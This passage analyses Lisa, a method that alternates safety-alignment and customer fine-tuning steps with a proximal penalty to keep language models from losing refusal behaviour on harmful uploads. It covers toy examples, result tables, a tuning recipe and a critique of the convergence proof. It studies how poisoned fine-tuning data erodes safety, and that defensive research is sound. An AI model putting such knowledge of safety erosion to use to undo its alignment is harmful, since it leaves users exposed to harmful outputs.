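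The provider could correct the objective without extra steps by raising the learning rate in the alignment state. At 100/900, multiplying the rate by nine lowers the delivered weight to 0.71, and also shortening the blocks to 10/90 lowers it to 0.52. Wang, Liu and colleagues use a related correction in their method, dividing each device's progress by the number of steps it took. A ninefold learning rate might well destabilize a language model. Huang and colleagues report neither this change nor shorter blocks.

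Shorter blocks would also make a good test of the conjecture. Runs at 10/90 and 100/900 can have the same total number of harmful steps and the same ratio, and differ mainly in how far the weights travel within a state. If excess drift is the main cause of the failure, the 10/90 run should be much safer. If the ratio or the amount of harmful training is the main cause, the two should score about the same. (The proximal term in Lisa acts on drift more directly, but it also slows learning from the harmful examples, so it doesn't separate the explanations as cleanly.)

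### What changes with AdamW and a real model

In the example, each state pulls less as the weight approaches that state's optimum, so the two pulls can balance at an intermediate point. AdamW weakens that balance because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. In the extreme case, every step has the same length whatever the gradient, and the weight eventually reaches the optimum of the state with more steps. At 300/700 with fixed steps of 0.001, the user state moves the weight up by as much as 0.7 per cycle and the alignment state moves it down by 0.3, so after a few cycles every user state ends with the weight at 1. In real training, the gradients are noisy and AdamW's steps do shrink near an optimum, so the effect is probably somewhere between these two cases. Still, a lopsided split could do more harm under AdamW than the table suggests.

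AdamW's memory of past gradients also works against short alignment states. If one optimizer runs throughout, gradients from the user state keep about 90% of their original weight in its average of squared gradients after 100 alignment steps. At 100/900, the user data therefore largely determines the step sizes in the alignment state. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026), a study of neural networks for physics problems, offers indirect evidence that this memory matters. It found that when the direction of Adam's updates was corrected, partly adjusting the stored averages to match improved results further in most settings.

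The memory also complicates giving alignment data more weight. Under plain gradient descent, multiplying the alignment loss f by nine has the same effect as multiplying the alignment learning rate by nine. If the alignment state had its own AdamW optimizer, AdamW would cancel most of the change in the loss's scale, so the provider would have to change the learning rate instead.

A language model also has millions of trainable weights, even in a small adapter, and the two losses don't conflict in every direction, so one set of weights can fit both safe answers and sentiment labels. This may explain why the one-weight example disagrees with Huang and colleagues' results. In the example, the summed gradient is 2w − 1, and its size at delivery is 0.70 at 900/100 and 0.245 at 500/500. Huang and colleagues found the norm closest to zero at 900/100. Their model had little left to learn from the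 safety examples and could probably learn the labels in few steps, so both gradients may have been small at nearly the same point. That can't happen in the example, because the two optima are one unit apart.

Finally, safety may not decline smoothly as the weights move. If an aligned model sits in a safe region with a steep edge, swings inside the region may do no harm, but a slightly longer user state could carry the model over the edge. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) summarizes earlier work on such regions and notes that fine-tuning does move weights outside them. If the edge is steep, the average position over a cycle matters less than the furthest point the run reaches, and drift could matter more than in the quadratic example.

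### Signs to monitor during a run

The most useful and most direct check is the share of flagged answers to a few hundred unseen malicious prompts, measured at the switching checkpoints. With 200 prompts the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a single measurement will reveal only a large change, but a trend over several cycles is easier to see. The loss on held-out safety examples takes less compute to measure and can be tracked between those checkpoints. The loss on the alignment data is a poor substitute because the model has partly memorized those examples.

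The model is worth testing at the end of both states. If it is safe after each alignment state and unsafe after each user state, as at 500/500 in the example, the blocks are too long or the learning rate is too high. If it is similarly unsafe after both states, as at 100/900, the alignment state no longer restores the safety lost in the user state, and shorter blocks alone will help little. The provider then needs more weight on the alignment data or fewer harmful examples in the upload.

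Drift between states is easy to log, but the provider should also log the distance from the aligned model. In the 100/900 example, the weight swings by only 0.09 per cycle but stays 0.94 from its starting value. For a LoRA adapter, the distance should be computed on the product BA, since doubling A and halving B changes both matrices but not the model. A provider could also build a danger direction for each base model and project the adapter's changes onto it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues' results are a reason to keep monitoring after the curve flattens, because in their run safety collapsed after the movement had slowed.

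When the norm of the summed gradient is near zero, the model may fit both datasets well, or two large gradients may point in opposite directions and cancel. A provider can distinguish these cases by also logging ‖∇f‖, ‖∇h‖ and the dot product ∇f·∇h. All of these measurements need much larger batches than the five examples used for a training step, or noise will dominate them.

Checking only at the switches may be too late. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo lost much of their tendency to refuse within five gradient steps on ordinary instruction data, and others in which models stayed stable for several steps and then failed rapidly. Learning rates and batch sizes differ between experiments, so five steps there may correspond to many more here, but a user state of 900 steps is long enough for such a failure. Measuring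 the held-out safety loss every 50 steps or so, at least during the first few user states, would catch it early enough for the provider to cut the state short.

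## Limiting drift with a proximal term

Alternation alone protects the model poorly with a 100/900 split, and an even split takes many more training steps. Huang and colleagues keep the 100/900 split and add a penalty on how far each state moves the weights. They call this method Lisa, short for "Lazy(i) safety alignment".

### The two subproblems

The penalty, called a proximal term, is (ρ/2) times the squared distance between the current weights and the last switching checkpoint, which is the copy of the weights saved when the previous state ended. Write w_t for the weights at the end of one user state and w̃_{t+1} for the weights at the end of the alignment state that follows it. One cycle of Lisa then consists of:

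- K1 steps on f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w_t‖², ending at w̃_{t+1};
- K2 steps on h(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w̃_{t+1}‖², ending at w_{t+1}.

The number ρ is the proximal intensity, and setting it to 0 gives BSO. Huang and colleagues use ρ = 1 and a 100/900 split by default. They write each subproblem as an exact minimization, although a few hundred gradient steps only approximate one.

The gradient of the penalty is ρ(w − c), where c is the checkpoint, so the change to the training loop is small:

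```
start from the aligned model's weights w
c = w
repeat T times:
    repeat K1 times:              # alignment state
        g = gradient of f on a batch + ρ(w − c)
        w = optimizer_step(w, g)
    c = w                         # new checkpoint
    repeat K2 times:              # user state
        g = gradient of h on a batch + ρ(w − c)
        w = optimizer_step(w, g)
    c = w                         # new checkpoint
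deliver w
```

At the start of a state, w equals c, so the penalty's gradient is zero and the first step is the same as in BSO. The pull back towards c then grows in proportion to the distance between w and c. w stops moving when this pull, whose size is ρ times the distance, cancels the loss gradient. A short state may end long before then, so the penalty mainly limits drift in long states.

AdamW changes how quickly the weights approach this balance but not where it lies. The balance depends on the scale of the weights and the loss. For a LoRA adapter, the natural way to code the penalty is to apply it to the two thin matrices B and A, because those are the trainable weights. The same ρ can then have a different effect if the adapter's rank or scaling factor changes.

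### An anchor that moves at every switch

The penalty pulls the weights toward the checkpoint c, which Lisa replaces twice per cycle. It therefore limits how far the weights move within one state, but not over the whole run. After twenty cycles, the model can be far from the aligned model even if no single state moved it much.

In Lisa, only the first alignment state uses the original aligned model as its anchor. *Safety Anchor* (2026), which uses Lisa as a baseline, describes it as controlling the distance between the fine-tuned model and the safe model, which would be a fixed anchor. A provider who implemented the fixed version by mistake would get a safer model that learns less, for reasons shown in the ablation below.

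Because the anchor moves, Lisa also can't guarantee that the model stays inside a safe region around its original weights. If safety drops sharply at the edge of that region, as some work on weight perturbations suggests, a series of small moves can still cross it. The alignment states have to bring the model back, and the penalty helps by limiting how far the model moves in each user state before the next alignment state begins.

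### The idea's source in federated learning

*Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (Li, Sahu and colleagues, 2018) proposed FedProx, a federated learning method that uses the same term. Each device starts from the shared model w^t and approximately minimizes F_k(w) + (μ/2)‖w − w^t‖², where F_k is the loss on its own data. The average of the resulting models becomes the anchor for the next round. The problem was much like the one in BSO, since a device that takes many steps on unusual data moves towards its own optimum and away from a model that suits all the devices. In the paper's experiments, a well-chosen μ made some diverging runs converge.

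Lisa applies the proximal term to training that alternates between two datasets. FedProx trains its devices in parallel from a common starting point, so one device's training doesn't undo another's before their weights are averaged. In Lisa, each state starts from the weights the other produced and there is no averaging, so the delivered weights still come from whichever state ran last.

Li and colleagues call μ a kind of re-parameterization of the number of local epochs. A strong penalty has much the same effect as stopping training early on a device. This is a useful way to think about Lisa too, and it suggests comparing Lisa with plain fine-tuning for fewer steps, which the experiments don't do. In Huang and colleagues' tests, plain fine-tuning for 4,000 steps gave a harmful score of 44.7 and an accuracy of 95.07%. Lisa at its default settings has a harmful score of about 40 to 41 with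 similar accuracy. The comparison isn't clean because the short run used a smaller upload, but stopping early might achieve more than half of Lisa's improvement on this easy task with a fraction of the computation.

### The one-weight example with a penalty

In the earlier example, where the safety loss pulls w towards 0 and the customer's loss pulls it towards 1, each step of a state with the penalty shrinks the remaining distance to that subproblem's minimum by the factor r = 1 − 0.001(1 + ρ). That minimum is only part of the way to the state's own optimum, and after K steps the weight has covered

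(1 − r^K)/(1 + ρ)

of the distance from the checkpoint to that optimum. However large K becomes, this share can't exceed 1/(1 + ρ). At 100/900 the numbers are:

| ρ | Share covered in alignment state | Share covered in user state | Delivered w, after many cycles | Delivered w, after 20 cycles from w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 59.4% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 9.1% | 41.7% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 6.1% | 9.1% | 0.62 | 0.60 |
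| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.50 | 0.165 |

Without a penalty, the user state covers about six times as large a share as the alignment state. With ρ = 10, the ratio falls to one and a half, because the user state reaches its cap with hundreds of steps left, while the shorter alignment state is still moving. The penalty thus removes most of the bias from the uneven split. Setting ρ = 10 gives a delivered weight of 0.62, the same as BSO at 500/500, but uses a fifth as many alignment steps per cycle.

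This could also explain Lisa's success without assuming that excess drift is harmful in itself. In the example, raising ρ from 0 to 10 reduces the swing between states from 0.089 to 0.038, but the swing was already a poor predictor of safety there. The outcome changes because the two states now pull with similar strength. Huang and colleagues find that larger values of ρ reduce drift, slow the rise of the alignment loss and bring the summed gradient ‖∇f + ∇h‖ close to zero, but better balance would also produce all three effects.

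The proximal term leaves some bias. *Linear Convergence in Federated Learning* (2021) showed that FedProx can settle at a point that doesn't minimize the original objective, even when every device takes the same number of steps. Similarly, if both states in the example ran long enough to solve their subproblems exactly, the delivered weight would be (1 + ρ)/(1 + 2ρ), which is 0.67 at ρ = 1 and 0.52 at ρ = 10. It approaches the true minimum of 0.5 only as ρ grows without limit.

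The last row of the table shows that a large ρ slows training. With ρ = 100, the weight would eventually settle almost exactly at 0.5, but each state moves it only 1% of the way to that state's optimum, so after 20 cycles it has reached only 0.165. The model looks very safe, with f at 0.014, mainly because it has hardly left its starting point.

Suppose that the customer's task also needs a second weight, v, to move from 0 to 1, which adds (v − 1)²/2 to h, and that the safety loss doesn't depend on v. The alignment state then leaves v unchanged, and each user state moves it closer to 1. With ρ = 10, v reaches 0.85 after 20 cycles and keeps climbing towards 1, while w stays near 0.6. With a fixed anchor at zero, no alignment data and the same ρ, both weights would stop at 0.09. A moving anchor therefore lets the weights move as far as the task requires, and holds them back only where the two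 datasets favour different values. With ρ = 100, however, even v reaches only 0.18 in 20 cycles, so the customer gets a poorly trained model.

Shorter blocks helped BSO, but at a fixed ρ they weaken the proximal penalty, because the weights don't move far enough in either state for it to have much effect. With ρ = 10 and 10/90 blocks, the delivered weight is 0.86 instead of 0.62. A provider who shortens the cycles of a working Lisa setup would therefore also have to raise ρ.

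### Harmful score and accuracy as ρ grows

Huang and colleagues varied ρ on their default test, with 10% harmful data and the 100/900 split:

| ρ | Harmful score | Fine-tuning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0 | 95.41 |
| 0.01 | 50.0 | 95.87 |
| 0.1 | 47.4 | 96.33 |
| 0.5 | 41.7 | 95.87 |
| 1 | 40.9 | 95.07 |
| 5 | 37.1 | 94.61 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 94.50 |

Any effect of the penalty is too small to detect reliably with 1,000 test prompts when ρ is 0.1 or less. The harmful score drops by 5.7 points between ρ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, and it flattens out above ρ = 5. Plain fine-tuning raises the score from the aligned model's 33.9 to 51.6. About 85% of that increase remains at ρ = 0, 40% at ρ = 1 and 14% at ρ = 10.

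Accuracy falls by less than a point over the whole range. With 872 test sentences, an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so some of that loss may be noise. Another table lists the default setting at 40.2 and 94.84% instead of 40.9 and 95.07%, which gives some idea of how much repeated runs vary.

On these figures ρ = 10 is a better choice for SST2 than the default of 1. It lowers the harmful score by a further 4.6 points, about twice the standard error of a difference, and costs 0.57 points of accuracy. The sweep stops at 10, so it doesn't show where accuracy starts to fall sharply. It must do so somewhere, since a very large ρ returns the aligned model, which can't do the task. (The paper's convergence proof also asks for a ρ above a certain threshold, but the threshold is a property of the losses that a provider would struggle to measure.)

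Sentiment labelling is among the easiest tasks a customer could ask for. The model can learn a large share of the labels with small changes to its weights, so a penalty on moving them does little harm here. The paper reports no such sweep for a harder task.

### Step splits with the penalty

Huang and colleagues do compare an easy and a hard task when they vary the split with ρ = 1. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems, on which the model has to produce the right final number:

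| K1/K2 | Harmful score, SST2 | Accuracy, SST2 (%) | Harmful score, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000/0 | 33.8 | 3.56 | 33.8 | 4.30 |
| 900/100 | 35.3 | 94.61 | 35.5 | 18.70 |
| 700/300 | 37.1 | 94.50 | 35.3 | 18.20 |
| 500/500 | 37.9 | 94.38 | 35.4 | 17.30 |
| 300/700 | 39.6 | 94.72 | 35.5 | 15.30 |
| 100/900 | 40.9 | 95.07 | 34.9 | 14.30 |
| 0/1000 | 32.0 | 86.01 | 34.0 | 4.20 |

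On SST2, the penalty roughly halves the effect of the split. The five runs that alternate differ by at most 5.6 points, compared with 11.1 for BSO. The penalty lowers the harmful score by 2.0 points at 900/100, 5.1 at 700/300, and 7 to 8 at the three splits with longer user states, which is consistent with the term having little effect in a short state.

Lisa at 100/900 is also safer than BSO at 500/500, with a harmful score of 40.9 against 46.0, and it takes little more than half as many total steps for the same number of user steps. This is probably the best practical argument for the penalty. Raising ρ also looks like a more efficient way to gain safety than raising K1. The 100/900 run with ρ = 10 has a harmful score of 36.3 and 94.50% accuracy, while the 500/500 run with ρ = 1 has 37.9 and 94.38%.

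On the math dataset, GSM8K, by contrast, the harmful score stays around 35 at every split, close to the aligned model's level, so there is little room to lower it. Accuracy falls from 18.7% to 14.3% as more steps go to the customer's data, while plain fine-tuning of the same model reaches 22.1%. Huang and colleagues say that on both datasets accuracy first rises and then falls as the number of steps on customer data increases, but in the GSM8K runs that alternate, it only falls.

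It isn't obvious why more training on math should make the model worse at math. The paper attributes this to the penalty, which it says holds the weights near their initial point when there are few alignment steps. That doesn't happen in the two-weight example, because the anchor advances after every user state, however long the alignment state is. The result would make sense if the runs had equal numbers of user steps instead of equal total lengths, since the 900/100 run would then renew its anchor nine times as often. But the 1000/0 run has no user steps, so the runs can't all have been matched that way. Elsewhere, the paper reports a GSM8K accuracy of 17.9% instead of 14.3% for the default setting, so part of the trend could be variation between runs.

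With the penalty, the 0/1000 run has a harmful score of 32.0 on SST2, the lowest in the column, even though the model sees no safety data during fine-tuning. Without the penalty, its score was 51.6. A run without alignment states never switches, so its anchor probably stayed at the aligned model throughout. The low score fits this explanation much better than one in which the code renewed the anchor every 1,000 steps. In the one-weight example with ρ = 1, twenty such blocks bring w to practically 1, which suggests that with renewed anchors the model would have reached the customer's optimum.

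A fixed anchor keeps the model safe by keeping it close to where it started, but this lowers accuracy on the customer's task. On SST2, accuracy is about nine points lower than with 100/900. On GSM8K, the 0/1000 run scores 4.20%, no better than the 1000/0 run that never trained on math. At ρ = 1, the model can still learn most sentiment labels but is apparently held too close to its starting point to learn any arithmetic.

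### Penalty and alternation tested separately

The ablation removes one component of Lisa at a time. These are averages over five uploads with between 0% and 30% harmful data:

| Method | Harmful score | Fine-tuning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 48.28 | 95.32 |
| Alternation alone (BSO) | 46.12 | 95.18 |
| Penalty alone | 32.46 | 87.02 |
| Both (Lisa) | 39.58 | 94.75 |

Alternation alone lowers the harmful score by 2.2 points at this split. The penalty alone lowers it by 15.8 points, to slightly below the aligned model's 33.9, but also lowers accuracy by 8.3 points. Most of the safety gain therefore comes from the penalty. Adding alternation to the penalty raises the harmful score by 7.1 points and recovers 7.7 points of accuracy.

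In the ablation, the penalty provides most of the protection, although the safety data was meant to protect the model and the penalty was meant to correct a side effect of uneven splits. Alternation matters largely because every switch moves the anchor, which lets the model learn the task.

Huang and colleagues conclude that both components are necessary, which is fair if the customer needs 95% accuracy and the provider insists on ρ = 1. But they leave out an obvious comparison with a weaker fixed penalty. With a smaller ρ, the penalty alone would give up some safety and recover some accuracy, and it might come close to Lisa's results without any alignment steps. In the example with a single weight, a fixed anchor at zero with ρ of about 0.6 gives the same w = 0.62 as Lisa with ρ = 10.

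The two-weight example is the reason to think that Lisa would still do better than a fixed anchor on harder tasks. A fixed anchor resists movement in every direction equally, including directions unrelated to safety, whereas safety data resists only movement that raises f. With a fixed ρ of 0.6, the harmless weight v also stops at 0.62, while under Lisa it continues towards 1. A sweep of ρ with and without alternation on a task like GSM8K would show whether language models behave this way.

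### The unexplained EWC baseline

Huang and colleagues also compare Lisa with a baseline they call EWC, whose results are hard to reconcile with the ablation. They describe EWC as adding the penalty ‖w − w_align‖² during fine-tuning, where w_align is the fixed aligned model. If the anchor in the penalty-alone run also stays fixed, both runs apply the same idea, possibly with different strengths. Yet over the same five uploads, EWC averages a harmful score of 42.94 and an accuracy of only 18.23%, while the penalty alone averages 32.46 and 87.02%.

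A badly chosen penalty strength doesn't easily explain EWC's results. If the penalty were far too strong, the model would hardly move and its harmful score should stay near 34, but the score rises to 46.5 when 30% of the upload is harmful. If the penalty were too weak, the model should learn the sentiment labels about as well as under plain fine-tuning, but EWC reaches only 45.18% on a clean upload and 8.72% when a fifth of the examples are harmful.

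The name suggests one possible reason. Elastic weight consolidation, the method that EWC stands for, doesn't penalize all weights equally. As *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) explains, it scales the cost of changing each weight by the Fisher information, an estimate of how sensitive the model's original behavior is to that weight. The penalty becomes roughly

(λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

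where wᵢ* is the original value of weight i, and it reduces to an ordinary squared distance when every Fᵢ is 1. If the experiments used the weighted version, the description in the paper leaves out something important. The loss on the safety examples starts near zero, so its gradients, and with them a Fisher estimate based on those examples, would be tiny. A run might then need an enormous λ to have any effect.

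The EWC baseline in *Vaccine*, an earlier paper by three of the same people, used a λ of one billion and a single adapter for both alignment and fine-tuning. If the Lisa experiments reused that setup, it would help explain the poor accuracy, but the paper doesn't confirm this. The missing detail matters because Huang and colleagues report a large win over EWC, including an accuracy advantage of more than 80 points in one comparison. That win shouldn't count as evidence against fixed anchors. The penalty-alone run is the more informative test, and it shows that a fixed anchor is the safest option as long as the task is easy.

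### Choosing ρ and the split

No value of ρ works everywhere. Li and colleagues tried 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on five federated datasets; 1 was best on three, 0.01 on one and 0.001 on one. An, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for the Lisa baseline in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* and chose 0.1, although the penalty did almost nothing at that value in Huang and colleagues' sweep. A provider has to tune ρ again for each base model, adapter setup and broad type of task, but not for every customer.

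The following order keeps the number of runs small:

1. Build a pilot upload from an ordinary task and a known share of harmful examples, say 10%, since the share in real uploads is unknown. Include at least one task that the base model finds hard, and take the harmful examples from a different source than the safety data.

2. Measure the aligned model and a plain fine-tuning run on the pilot. The aligned model's harmful score is about the best that Lisa can be expected to reach, and the plain run shows the accuracy that customers would otherwise get. Decide at this point how much accuracy is worth giving up.

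3. Start at 100/900 and run ρ = 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, keeping the number of user steps the same in every run. Among the values that keep accuracy within the limit, take the one with the lowest harmful score. Where two scores differ by less than two or three points, take the smaller ρ, because it leaves more room for harder tasks. Finer steps are rarely worth the compute.

4. If accuracy is too low while the harmful score sits near the aligned model's, ρ is too high for the task. Lower it, or run more cycles if the distance from the aligned model is still growing steadily at the end of the run. The GSM8K results at the default setting look like this case.

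5. If the harmful score is still too high at the largest ρ that the accuracy limit allows, raise K1, for instance to 300/700 and then 500/500. This costs more computing time per job, so it comes after the sweep of ρ. Keep K1 + K2 constant while doing so, because a change in cycle length also changes how strongly a given ρ acts.

6. Repeat the chosen setting with two or three random seeds and test the delivered weights on prompts that played no part in the tuning. Picking the best of several noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is.

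A fixed ρ will still be wrong for some uploads, and the provider can't run a sweep for every job. Li and colleagues tested a rule that raises the penalty μ by 0.1 whenever the loss increases and lowers it by 0.1 after the loss has fallen for five rounds in a row. It worked well on two synthetic datasets, even from deliberately bad starting values. For Lisa, the rule would naturally use the loss on held-out safety examples, measured at each switching checkpoint. Useful values of ρ in Huang and colleagues' sweep run from about 0.5 to 10, so the steps of 0.1 would need rescaling, and doubling or halving ρ is probably a better fit. The provider would also need to check accuracy separately, because a steadily rising ρ keeps the safety loss low by stopping training.

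## What the convergence proof shows

Huang and colleagues support the proximal term with experiments and a convergence theorem. The theorem holds in outline, but it applies to an idealized version of Lisa, and the paper claims more for the theorem than the proof establishes.

### The theorem

As before, w̃_t and w_t are the weights at the end of the t-th alignment state and of the user state that follows it. The theorem assumes that each state finds the exact minimum of its loss plus the penalty. It has four further conditions:

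- Both losses are L-smooth.
- A function D that combines the two losses with the penalty, called the potential, has the Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz (KL) property with some exponent θ.
- Some subsequence of the pairs (w̃_t, w_t) converges.
- The proximal intensity ρ is greater than L.

Then, as the number of cycles T grows,

‖∇f(w̃_T) + ∇h(w_T)‖ → 0.

The exponent θ determines how fast the norm converges to zero. If θ = 0, the norm reaches zero after finitely many cycles. If 0 < θ ≤ 1/2, it eventually shrinks by at least a fixed factor per cycle, which is called linear convergence. If 1/2 < θ < 1, it falls like a power of 1/T, which is sublinear convergence.

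A loss is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved: ‖∇f(w) − ∇f(w′)‖ ≤ L‖w − w′‖ for all w and w′. L therefore limits how sharply the loss can curve. In the one-weight example from the earlier sections, where f = w²/2 and h = (w − 1)²/2, both losses have L = 1.

The KL property is a limit on flatness. Take a function g and a point x̄ where its gradient is zero. At every nearby point x whose value is slightly above g(x̄), the property requires

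‖∇g(x)‖ ≥ C · (g(x) − g(x̄))^θ

for some positive constant C. The gradient can fade as x approaches x̄, but only at a rate tied to the height still left to fall. The function x² satisfies this with θ = 1/2, and the flatter x⁴ with θ = 3/4.

This is probably the safest of the conditions to assume. *Proximal alternating minimization and projection methods for nonconvex problems* (Attouch, Bolte and colleagues, 2008) cites Łojasiewicz's 1963 proof that every real-analytic function (one that equals its power series near each point) satisfies the inequality with θ at least 1/2 and below 1. Llama2 consists of analytic operations, so its loss satisfies it too, although nobody knows its θ. The finite-time case, θ = 0, hardly applies here because the gradient would have to stay above a fixed size right up to x̄ and then vanish, which a smooth loss can't do.

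The third condition holds whenever the weights stay within a bounded region. It can fail with cross-entropy because, if a model can fit every example, the loss may keep falling towards zero as the weights grow, without reaching a minimum at any finite weights. AdamW's weight decay works against this growth, but the theorem doesn't include weight decay.

### The proof in three steps

**The summed gradient equals a movement.** At the exact minimum of each state's penalized loss, the loss gradient and the penalty's pull cancel:

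∇f(w̃_{t+1}) = ρ(w_t − w̃_{t+1})

∇h(w_{t+1}) = ρ(w̃_{t+1} − w_{t+1})

Adding the two lines removes w̃_{t+1} from the right-hand side:

∇f(w̃_{t+1}) + ∇h(w_{t+1}) = ρ(w_t − w_{t+1}).

The quantity in the theorem is therefore ρ times the distance between the model's weights at the end of one user state and its weights at the end of the next. The remaining step is to show that this distance goes to zero.

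**The potential falls in every cycle.** The potential is

D(w̃, w) = f(w̃) + h(w) + (ρ/2)‖w̃ − w‖².

The proof treats the two checkpoints as separate variables. The alignment state minimizes D over w̃ with w fixed, and the user state minimizes D over w with w̃ fixed. D therefore never increases, whatever the value of ρ.

The proof needs something stronger, namely that D falls by an amount tied to how far the weights move. The penalty adds an upward curvature of ρ in every direction, and an L-smooth loss can curve downwards by at most L. The penalized loss then curves upwards by at least ρ − L, so its minimum lies below any point at distance d by at least (ρ − L)d²/2. Applying this to both states gives

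D(w̃_t, w_t) − D(w̃_{t+1}, w_{t+1}) ≥ ((ρ − L)/2) · (‖w_{t+1} − w_t‖² + ‖w̃_{t+1} − w̃_t‖²).

Cross-entropy can't go below zero, so D can't either, and its total fall over the whole run is finite. The squared movements therefore have a finite sum, which forces them towards zero. By the first step, the summed gradient goes to zero as well. (One version of the theorem in the paper's appendix allows ρ = L. The factor ρ − L is then zero and this argument gives nothing.)

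**The KL property turns descent into a rate.** Let r_t be the height of D above its limit after t cycles. The KL property bounds r_t by a power of D's gradient. At the end of a cycle that gradient has size ρ‖w_t − w_{t−1}‖, and the descent inequality bounds this movement by the fall in D. Together they give

r_{t−1} − r_t ≥ (positive constant) · r_t^{2θ}.

If θ = 1/2, each cycle removes at least a fixed share of r. If θ = 3/4, the guaranteed progress is proportional to r^1.5, so it becomes a smaller share of r as r shrinks. In that case, r falls roughly like 1/T² and the gradient norm like 1/T.

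The printed derivation contains several slips. A reversed sign makes the residual r_t grow from one cycle to the next when it should shrink, a later line is missing a factor of 2, and the gradient of D uses weights from the wrong cycle. Correcting these slips doesn't change the three kinds of rate, but the printed constants are not reliable for calculations.

The argument also has a gap, because the KL inequality holds only near the limit and Huang and colleagues apply it to every cycle. Attouch and colleagues prove the missing step for a closely related algorithm. They show that once the iterates come close enough to a limit point, at a low enough value of the potential, they stay near it and the whole sequence converges. Their proof uses a descent inequality of the same form, so it should carry over to Lisa when ρ is greater than L.

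### Two gradients at two different points

Huang and colleagues describe the limit as a stationary point of f + h, the original objective. A stationary point of f + h is a single set of weights w at which ∇f(w) + ∇h(w) = 0. The theorem instead evaluates ∇f at the end of the alignment state and ∇h at the end of the user state. These two points don't have to meet. If the pair converges to (w̃*, w*), the cancellation of forces in the alignment state gives

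w̃* − w* = −∇f(w̃*)/ρ.

The two limits coincide only if ∇f(w̃*) is zero. ∇h(w*) is then zero too, so both losses must be stationary at the same weights. A large model that can fit both the safety data and a clean upload may come close to meeting this condition. The gap between the limits is likely to be widest when the upload is poisoned, because the two losses then conflict most.

In general, the limit is a stationary point of D. The gradient of f + h at the delivered weights w* equals ∇f(w*) − ∇f(w̃*), and L-smoothness bounds its size by (L/ρ)‖∇f(w̃*)‖. A larger ρ tightens the bound, but no finite ρ makes it zero while the two losses still conflict.

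In the one-weight example, exact solving gives w̃* = ρ/(1 + 2ρ) and w* = (1 + ρ)/(1 + 2ρ), while the minimum of f + h is at 0.5:

| ρ | Limit of alignment states, w̃* | Delivered limit, w* | Gradient of f + h at w* | Cycles to get 99% of the way from w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.917 | 0.833 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.476 | 0.524 | 0.048 | 25 |
| 100 | 0.498 | 0.502 | 0.005 | 232 |

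The sum ∇f(w̃*) + ∇h(w*) is exactly zero in every row, so all four runs converge fully by the theorem's measure. The measure is even less informative without a penalty. With ρ = 0 and exact solving, the alignment state goes to 0 and the user state to 1. Both gradients are then zero, and so is their sum from the first cycle, yet the customer receives the same weights as after plain fine-tuning.

When ρ is greater than L, Lisa's limit w*, the model the customer gets, is a stationary point of h + F. Here F(w) is the smallest value of f(w̃) + (ρ/2)‖w̃ − w‖² over all w̃. F is called the Moreau envelope of f, and it is never larger than f. In effect, exact Lisa trains the delivered model on the full customer loss and a softened safety loss. In the example, F is f multiplied by ρ/(1 + ρ), so at ρ = 1 safety counts half as much as the customer's task, even though the objective gives them equal weight.

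Attouch and colleagues present the same potential as a relaxation of the problem of minimizing f + h, with ρ as the relaxation parameter. They also treat a special case that illustrates the gap. In this case, each loss is zero inside some region of weight space and infinite outside it. One region contains the safe models, and the other contains the useful models, meaning those that do the customer's task. Exact alternation with the penalty then becomes alternating projection, which moves to the nearest safe model, then to the nearest useful one, and repeats. If the regions overlap, the process can settle on a model that is both safe and useful. If they don't, a run that settles at the closest pair ends with one point in each region, and the provider delivers the useful one.

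The gap is also relevant to the conjecture that excess drift between states makes BSO unsafe. The theorem shows that w_t stops changing from one cycle to the next, but it doesn't show that drift disappears, because the distance between w̃ and w settles at ‖∇f(w̃*)‖/ρ. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the norm of ∇f + ∇h at a single set of weights approaches zero when ρ is large. This result is stronger than the theorem predicts, though it fits the L/ρ bound.

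### Whether ρ must be greater than L

According to the abstract, "a sufficient large proximal factor is necessary to guarantee Lisa's convergence", but the proof shows only that ρ > L is sufficient.

The argument for necessity is that the bound on the gradient norm contains a factor of 1/√(ρ − L), which becomes infinite as ρ falls to L. Huang and colleagues infer that the gradient itself becomes unbounded. But a gradient can be very small even when its upper bound is infinite. In the one-weight example with ρ = L = 1, starting from w = 0, the size of the summed gradient is 0.5 after the first cycle, then 0.125, then 0.031. In general, each cycle multiplies it by (ρ/(1 + ρ))², which is below 1 for every positive ρ. Smaller values of ρ give faster convergence, although to a worse point.

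The example reflects a general property of convex losses. The proof uses L only to limit how far a loss can curve downwards, and a convex loss never curves downwards. When f and h are convex, the factor (ρ − L)/2 in the descent inequality therefore improves to ρ/2, and the argument works for any positive ρ.

Mathematicians knew the convex case well before Lisa. *The asymptotic behavior of the composition of two resolvents* (2005) studies what happens when two maps called resolvents are applied alternately. For a convex loss, the resolvent maps a checkpoint to the point that minimizes the loss plus the penalty, so applying one resolvent and then the other is one exact cycle of Lisa. The paper allows any positive scale γ, which corresponds to 1/ρ, and its associated problem is to find a pair of points (x, y) rather than a single point.

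Language-model losses aren't convex, but ρ > L isn't the only way to get convergence there either. Attouch and colleagues add a "cost to move" to each state. In Lisa's terms, the alignment state would minimize

f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w_t‖² + (1/(2λ))‖w − w̃_t‖².

The last term pulls the weights towards where they were at the end of the previous alignment state, and the user state gets a matching term. This extra pull guarantees enough descent by itself, so their result holds for every positive ρ and doesn't require f or h to be smooth. The pull can be very weak, since λ can be any fixed value, however large. For these algorithms, they prove that the weights either go to infinity or converge to a critical point of D, with the same three kinds of rate. A provider could add the term to Lisa, but this would require storing another copy of the adapter.

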